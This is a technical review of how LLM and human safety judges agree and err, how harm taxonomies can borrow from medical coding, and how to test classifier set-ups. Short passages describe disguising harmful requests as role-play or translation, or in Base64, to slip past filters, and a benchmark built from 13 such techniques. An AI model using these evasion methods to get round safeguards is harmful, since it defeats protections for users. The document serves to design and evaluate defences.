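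Better wording of a category can't settle a dispute about values. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with people on 14 annotation tasks. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, alpha, a measure of agreement, averaged 0.61 between people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 when people were compared with each model except the oldest. On the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 for the same models. When a model judge disagrees with a human label on a contested category, another person might well have disagreed too.

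According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, a single correct label makes sense when the guidelines prescribe one interpretation, but not when they are meant to record a range of views. A company's harm policy normally prescribes one interpretation, so the company can decide whether a caste stereotype, for example, counts as hate. Agreement between judges then measures how consistently they apply that decision.

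### Coarse and fine labels on the same texts

No published study appears to isolate how the number of harm categories affects agreement between judges. Several studies compare coarse and fine labels on the same texts, but the two conditions also differ in some other way.

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, people agreed more on whether a text expressed an evaluation (alpha 0.38) than on whether it expressed a judgement of someone's conduct (at most 0.19). This fits the hate and harassment example, but the narrower label is also harder to define. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) reports that annotators agreed less at deeper levels of software-engineering taxonomies. Agreement fell much less in a taxonomy whose labels often matched words in the text, suggesting that depth matters less when the categories are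 easy to recognize.

Agreement can depend as much on what judges are asked as on how detailed the question is. For *ATBench* (2026), three annotators labeled 50 unsafe agent records by the source of the risk, how the agent failed, and the resulting harm. They matched the final labels for risk source and harm 84.7% of the time on average, but only 67.3% of the time for how the agent failed.

In *MexHat*, kappa was higher for finer labels (0.514) than for three classes (0.416), the opposite of the expected pattern. If each fine label belongs to one of the three classes, raw agreement can't have been higher on the fine labels, since annotators who chose the same fine label also chose the same class. Warrens's proof shows that kappa can still be higher. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, agreement was about the same on harmfulness (kappa 0.820) and on category (0.839), but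 the annotators only had to accept or reject a proposed category, which is much easier than choosing one from a list.

*Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) comes closest to a direct test. It divided 24 annotators into two groups. One group decided only whether comments were hate speech, using the definition in Maltese criminal law. The other answered a series of narrower questions, such as whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted migrants, and the researchers derived a yes or no from the answers. They argue that a reliable binary verdict has to rest on such smaller decisions. But the groups worked from different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels.

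A cleaner test would have the same judges label the same texts under two policies, a short one and a longer one that divides each of the short policy's categories into several. The researchers would then replace each fine label with its parent category. If agreement on the parent categories matched agreement under the short policy, the extra categories would have caused disputes only between categories with the same parent. If it was lower, the longer list would also have made judges disagree more about the parent category.

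Some disagreement between judges may be random variation within each judge, so each would need to be run several times. O'Herlihy and Català had their auditing model rate 100 contested decisions 1,000 times each as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible under the rules. Even at the least random setting, the most common rating appeared in fewer than 80% of runs for half of the decisions. They had chosen 50 of the decisions because their ratings seemed unstable, so this result overstates how much ratings vary in ordinary cases.

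A stable overall score can hide changes in individual verdicts. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), Claude Haiku's kappa with human labels stayed between 0.363 and 0.427 over ten runs, but the model could have made different mistakes each time. An operator should compare the verdicts on each text as well as the overall scores.

### When judges share an error

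High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when judges make the same mistakes, as Jev and the LLM judges often did. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Each judge adds independent evidence when ρ is 0, but the whole panel provides only as much evidence as one judge when ρ is 1.

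GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60 on 300 pairs of replies from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote matched the reference 68.0% of the time, less than their average individual accuracy of 71%. Adding five smaller open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 2.0 to 3.1 and majority accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%.

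Judges can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers matched the majority answer of 100 people. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Kohli estimates that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes, and it did no better than its best member.

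Both studies count any departure from the reference label as an error, so some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels or defensible readings. O'Herlihy and Català examined this on Reddit. When a moderation model approved posts that human moderators had removed, their auditing model found the approval defensible under the written rules in about 80% of cases. In about 6% of decisions, the moderation model agreed with the human moderators, but the auditing model found no rule to support the shared decision.

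The 80% figure may be too high, because the auditing model receives a proposed decision and may be inclined to justify it. When people rated 30 of the cases, their ratings correlated at 0.66 with the model's. To tell shared errors from flawed labels, an operator could have people who know the policy review a sample of texts and cite the rule behind each verdict. The sample should include texts on which all the judges agree, because a review limited to disputed texts would miss the errors that all the judges share.

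## What medical coding implies for the design of a harm taxonomy

Research on medical coding is a good guide to how well a classifier picks labels from a long list, but a poor one for judging how well it recognizes that no label applies. Designers of harm taxonomies can therefore use some of the findings directly but have to adapt or discard others.

### What the two tasks share

Medical coding and harm classification both have rare labels that matter, such as rare diseases and requests for nerve agents. In safety data, examples are scarce even when the list of categories is very short. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small guards on about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. They merged 12 standard hazards into seven categories, partly because some hazards, such as weapons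 and child sexual abuse, had too few examples. Even after the merge, only about 1,300 prompts concerned self-harm.

Medical code sets and harm taxonomies both have labels that nearly duplicate each other. DiagSafe's taxonomy of 11 parents and 84 leaves, for example, separates encouraging suicide from glorifying it, and sexualizing minors from exploiting them.

The hierarchies in medical coding and harm taxonomies are more useful for reporting than for recognizing individual categories. ICD groups diseases that people want to count together, which may not be the ones a classifier would group. In the full DiagSafe tree, Li and colleagues put gambling and animal abuse under "Violent & Illegal Activities", and harmful advice under "Misinformation, Disinformation & Confabulation". A judge could easily recognize dangerous medical advice but reject the misinformation category above it.

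### Where the tasks differ

Every discharge summary in MIMIC-III has at least one code, according to *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding* (2021), whereas most messages to a chatbot are harmless. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

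When harm is this rare, most flags can be wrong even if the guard looks accurate in tests. One of the guards trained by Cruz Filho and colleagues flagged 70.8% of harmful prompts and 3.8% of harmless ones. Nine in ten prompts in their benchmark are harmful, so 99.4% of the guard's flags were correct. On a million messages of which 500 were harmful, the same rates would produce about 354 correct flags and 38,000 false ones. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, because many of the benchmark's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. But for even half of the flags to be correct, the guard could flag no more than about 0.035% of harmless messages.

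Every leaf adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly assigned each of 84 leaves to 0.01% of harmless texts, and never two to the same text, it would flag 0.84% of those texts. A wrong extra code in a medical record appears alongside correct ones, but a wrong label in a safety system can block a harmless request.

ICD also has official guidelines, while companies and experts disagree about what counts as harm. OpenAI reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Medical labels contain errors too, as Searle and colleagues found, but a reviewer can check a disputed code against the official guidelines.

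A company can write its own rulebook. When Li and colleagues gave three safety experts the specification for the relevant label, all three agreed on almost 98% of 236 chatbot replies. Automated judges gained less from the same specifications. Kappa between pairs of judges was 0.56 to 0.77 with a generic prompt and 0.53 to 0.80 with the label's specification, but 0.83 to 0.86 with criteria written for the specific prompt being answered. An operator can't write such criteria in advance for live messages, and generating them for each message would take another model call.

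People also disguise harmful requests to get past a filter, which doctors have little reason to do with a diagnosis. Li and colleagues rewrote direct harmful requests as parts of ordinary tasks, such as role-play or translation. The share of unsafe replies from 11 chatbots rose to between 1.9 and 8.4 times its level on the study's main test set. The study tested chatbots, not classifiers, but the same disguises could mislead a search step. A weapons request inside a short story may have a vector close to those of creative writing, and one encoded in Base64 shares no words with any definition.

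### Intent and severity

A tree of topics doesn't capture what someone wants to do with the information. A nurse, a novelist and a person in crisis can all ask about the same overdose. OpenAI notes in a post about recognizing context that signs of danger sometimes appear only gradually over a conversation. In those cases, a judge couldn't choose the right leaf from any single message.

Adding intent as another category can make the taxonomy harder to use. Cruz Filho and colleagues had a category for harmful advice alongside categories for the acts themselves, such as fraud and drug offences. Their models identified only about 14% of the texts in the advice category, and labelled most of the rest as safe or as illicit acts. They attribute this to the category's definition, because both small and large models failed on it. They propose limiting the category to harmful specialized advice, such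 as medical or legal advice, and classifying advice on how to commit an act under that act.

Two facts weaken that argument. The small models were trained on the large model's labels, so they would be expected to repeat its mistakes. The researchers had also widened the category beyond the standard definition that the large model had learned. The categories do overlap, though, since advice on laundering money counts as both advice and crime.

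ICD has separate codes for an injury and its cause. A harm taxonomy could similarly have separate fields for the topic, the act (requesting a method, encouraging, glorifying or discussing) and the severity. DiagSafe's three suicide leaves, for methods, encouragement and glorification, would then become one topic with three possible acts. *SafeAtlas-VL* already combines its harm categories with a separate five-level scale.

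The judgment can still be hard when the fields are separate. Injuries and their causes were among the hardest codes for the systems that Yock and colleagues tested. A judge would also have to return the fields grouped by harm, so that the severity of one violation isn't attached to another.

### Which medical findings carry over

Guards that learn a separate output for each harm also detect rare labels poorly. Cruz Filho and colleagues gave rare categories more weight in training. Without that weighting, one small network's F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20, and the share of all harmful prompts it flagged fell from 49% to 26%. This was a single training run, but the effect is large. The finding applies less to an LLM judge, which can work from a written definition without labelled examples.

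Errors on rare labels can have worse consequences in safety than in medical coding. In the Russian diagnosis test, Kopanichuk and colleagues found that misclassified cases from rare groups of codes often ended up in common groups. The guards trained by Cruz Filho and colleagues mostly labelled the harms they missed as "safe", so the harmful texts would pass, but GGuard usually chose a neighbouring harm. An operator therefore needs to check which kind of error its own guard makes.

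Rare harms, like rare medical codes, probably need written definitions, but the judge doesn't have to search for them because a policy with 84 short definitions fits in a single prompt. In tests by Yock and colleagues, access to search and reference tools raised F1 on rare codes from 0.153 to 0.281 for Qwen 3.5 Plus and from 0.134 to 0.304 for GLM-5 Turbo. On common codes, Qwen 3.5 Plus did slightly better without the tools.

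Training on the hierarchy would probably help a harm classifier no more than it helps a medical coding model. Cheng and colleagues argue that distances in the ICD tree alone do little to improve the classification of rare codes, which models still confuse with similar common ones. A classifier can learn about a rare harm from sibling categories only if they resemble it, and gambling has little in common with animal abuse. Generating more examples of the rare harm is a more direct remedy.

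Medical coders also learn which codes occur together, which *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (2025) describes as a main strategy in the field. Current safety data can rarely support this. Of the 25,997 unsafe prompts in the main training set used by Cruz Filho and colleagues, only 13 had two categories. The labels came from a guard that nearly always assigns one category, so many more of the prompts may fit several. Someone would have to relabel them before a model could learn which categories occur together.

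The shortlist ceiling applies unchanged to category labels, because a judge choosing from a shortlist can't assign a category that isn't on it. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) proves a similar limit for product recommendations. On one dataset, nine language models and three trained rankers all scored below 16% on a measure of how well they used their own shortlists, so a designer should measure the judge separately from the search. The ceiling limits safe/unsafe verdicts less, because a judge can still flag a text if another violated rule is on the list or the prompt lets it report an unlisted harm.

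Choosing a branch too early is also a risk for harm classifiers. The medical classifier built by Kopanichuk and colleagues identified the first letter of the ICD code, which marks a broad group of diseases, for 77.5% of diagnoses. If it had then considered only codes under that letter, its accuracy could not have exceeded 77.5%. Yet its list of ten candidates contained the right category 93% of the time, so the list must have included codes under other letters.

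Rules that link labels probably matter more for harm policies than for ICD. In one test by Chen and colleagues, only 30 of 541 correct codes depended on an explicit link to another code. Their system found 20 of the 30, while two others found three and six. Removing the rules lowered its overall F1 only from 0.51 to 0.49, so an average score barely reflects their effect. In *SafePyramid*, by contrast, exceptions and conditions changed much of the correct answer in a single conversation. A harm judge's prompt should therefore include each leaf together with its exceptions, even if that makes the prompt longer.

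### Four set-ups for 84 leaves

In DiagSafe's tree, for example, each parent has between 2 and 15 leaves, with an average of 7.6. (The tree also has a middle level, which this example ignores.) Suppose the judge must list every violated leaf, each definition takes 60 tokens, and the text and instructions take 600. Adding the parent's name to a leaf takes another six tokens, and the shortlist has 15 leaves.

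| Set-up | Calls to the judge | Tokens read | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves only | 1 | 5,640 | Misreads an ambiguous leaf or confuses similar ones |
| Full paths | 1 | 6,144 | Confuses similar leaves |
| Top-down | 1, plus 1 per accepted parent | 1,260 with no parent, about 2,320 with one, 3,380 with two | Rejects the right parent and never reads the leaf |
| Shortlist | 1, after a search | 1,500 | Never reads a leaf that the search dropped |

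Top-down classification uses the least compute on harmless texts if the judge correctly rejects all 11 parents. It also gives the judge two chances to reject a false alarm, once at the parent and once at the leaf. But a harmful text has to pass both steps. For example, the sender of a message might pose as a bank and ask for card numbers. In DiagSafe's tree, fraud is under "Violent & Illegal Activities", impersonation under "Manipulation & Deceptive Persuasion" and financial data under "Privacy Violations & Information Disclosure". If all three leaves applied and the judge accepted each parent 90% of the time, independently, it would reach all three leaves only 73% of the time.

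Checking the leaves under every parent would remove that risk, but would take 12 calls and 12,900 tokens, more than twice as many as the full-path prompt.

With a shortlist, the model processes about a quarter as much text as with the full-path prompt, but the difference in cost may be smaller. A full-path prompt can start with the same policy text every time, which many model servers can store and reuse, whereas the shortlist changes with each message. Longer definitions strengthen the case for a shortlist. At 300 tokens per leaf, a leaves-only prompt would have 25,800 tokens and a shortlist prompt 5,100.

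With short definitions, full paths are a sensible starting point for a policy of this size. They keep every leaf available and use only about 500 more tokens than the leaves alone. Their advantage in accuracy may be small, since clear definitions already resolve ambiguous names.

### Keeping severe harms out of the pruning

An operator who prefers a shortlist or a top-down judge can still have the judge check every text for the rare harms that would do the most damage, whatever the search returned or whichever parents the judge accepted. In DiagSafe's tree, these harms might be the seven leaves on weapons of mass destruction and explosives, four on the sexual exploitation and grooming of children, and one on suicide methods. Including these 12 leaves would add at most 720 tokens to the prompt.

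Suppose a search puts the right leaf on the shortlist for 80% of disguised weapons requests, and the judge picks that leaf 90% of the time when it is there. The judge would then classify 72% of the requests correctly. If the shortlist always included the right leaf, that would rise to 90%, assuming the longer prompt didn't make the judge less accurate.

Chen and colleagues use similar safeguards in medical coding. They split their shortlist about evenly among the findings in a note, so one finding can't fill it. They also check certain combination codes separately whenever all the component codes are present, even if the search missed the combination. Their judge rates each code "supported", "possible" or "not supported", and the system keeps the first two groups. A harm judge could keep "possible" verdicts for the 12 severe leaves and require "supported" for the rest. That would catch more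 severe harm but cause more false alarms, so the "possible" cases should go to a reviewer instead of being blocked automatically.

The exemption also has to hold when the policy changes. Operators of *SingGuard* can give the guard its full taxonomy or only a subset for a particular task. A company that uses subsets could require each one to include the severe leaves.

### Annotating finely and reporting coarsely

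ICD coders assign the narrowest code, and statisticians add the codes up into broader groups. The same division of labour suits harm data. If annotators record the narrowest categories, software can work out the parent categories and regroup the labels when the policy changes. If annotators record only parent categories, someone has to reread every text before the operator can split a category. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, fine labels also let other companies map the results onto their own policies.

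Reporting results only for parent categories can hide a weakness. Three chatbots tested by Li and colleagues had rates of unsafe replies within 0.3 points of each other on crime and violence, but up to 8.3 points apart on the animal-welfare subcategory within it. A public summary could report results for the 11 parent categories, while the developers keep the results for the leaf categories.

Annotators who can't tell whether a text encourages suicide or glorifies it should be able to stop at the parent category instead of guessing. If they often stop at the same parent, the designer would know to merge its leaves or define them better.

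### A test to choose between the set-ups

A fair comparison would give all four set-ups the same judge, definitions and texts, and vary only how the judge reaches the leaves. BELLS-O is a partial template for this. Waibl and colleagues ran each of 33 systems five times on their content-moderation tests and reported detection and false alarms with 95% intervals, along with delay and cost. They paraphrased the machine-written prompts to remove the generator's style, which a guard might otherwise recognize. But their test set leaves out borderline texts, which a test of neighbouring leaves would need.

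| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe recall | Share of harmful texts that the judge flags under any leaf |
| False alarms | Share of harmless texts that it flags, with ordinary texts and lookalikes counted separately |
| Leaf macro-F1 | Average of the 84 leaves' F1 scores |
| Shortlist recall | Share of correct leaves that the search keeps, or that top-down classification reaches |
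| Repeatability | Share of texts that receive the same set of leaves in all five runs, with the leaves in a new order each time |

The operator should calculate unsafe recall and shortlist recall separately for the 12 severe leaves and for disguised requests. To build the disguised set, the operator can follow Waibl and colleagues, who rewrote 720 prompts with 13 techniques, including codes, role-play and rare languages, to make 6,406 test cases.

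Two extra runs would show whether the errors come from the search or the judging. In one, the researchers would give the top-down judge the correct parents. In the other, they would add any missing correct leaves to the shortlist. If the scores hardly improved, most errors would come from the judging, and a better search would help little. This was largely true of RePolicy, the guard built by Jiang and colleagues, which usually selected the right policy even when its verdict was wrong.

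Before seeing the results, the operator should set limits on how many severe harms a set-up may miss and how many harmless texts it may flag. The operator could then reject any set-up that exceeds either limit and choose the one with the best leaf macro-F1 from the rest. If the leading set-ups were too close to separate, the cheapest would be the reasonable choice.

### How many labelled texts the test needs

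A small sample says little about a single leaf. If a judge finds 18 of 20 examples, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. These figures come from the Wilson interval, where p is the measured share, n the number of texts and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If each text counts toward only one leaf, 200 examples for each of 84 leaves requires 16,800 labelled texts. Three annotators who each spend a minute on every text would need 840 hours in total, not including time to resolve disagreements.

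Finding the texts could be harder than labelling them. If a harm appeared in 0.05% of messages, a random sample would need about 400,000 messages to contain 200 examples. At 0.01%, it would need two million. The operator would have to write or generate many examples, or search for likely ones. If the operator searched with the same system that builds the shortlist, the sample would omit the texts that the system tends to miss, and the measured shortlist recall would be too high.

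Choosing a set-up requires fewer texts than measuring every leaf. The operator could collect 200 examples for each of the 12 severe leaves and 20 for each of the 72 ordinary leaves, a total of 3,840. If overall recall on the 1,440 texts for the ordinary leaves were 90%, the interval would be about 88% to 91%, although recall for individual leaves would remain uncertain.

Using the same texts for every set-up also makes differences easier to detect. Suppose full paths lead to the right leaf for 60 of the 1,440 texts that top-down classification gets wrong, and the reverse happens for 30. Accuracy is then 2.1 points higher with full paths, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 3.4.

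Measuring false alarms takes a much larger sample but less labelling. If a judge flags none of 300 harmless texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 false flags in a million harmless messages. If it flags none of 3,000, the upper limit is about 0.1%. An operator could instead run the judge on 100,000 random messages and have people review only the ones it flags. If it flagged 1%, they would read 1,000 texts.
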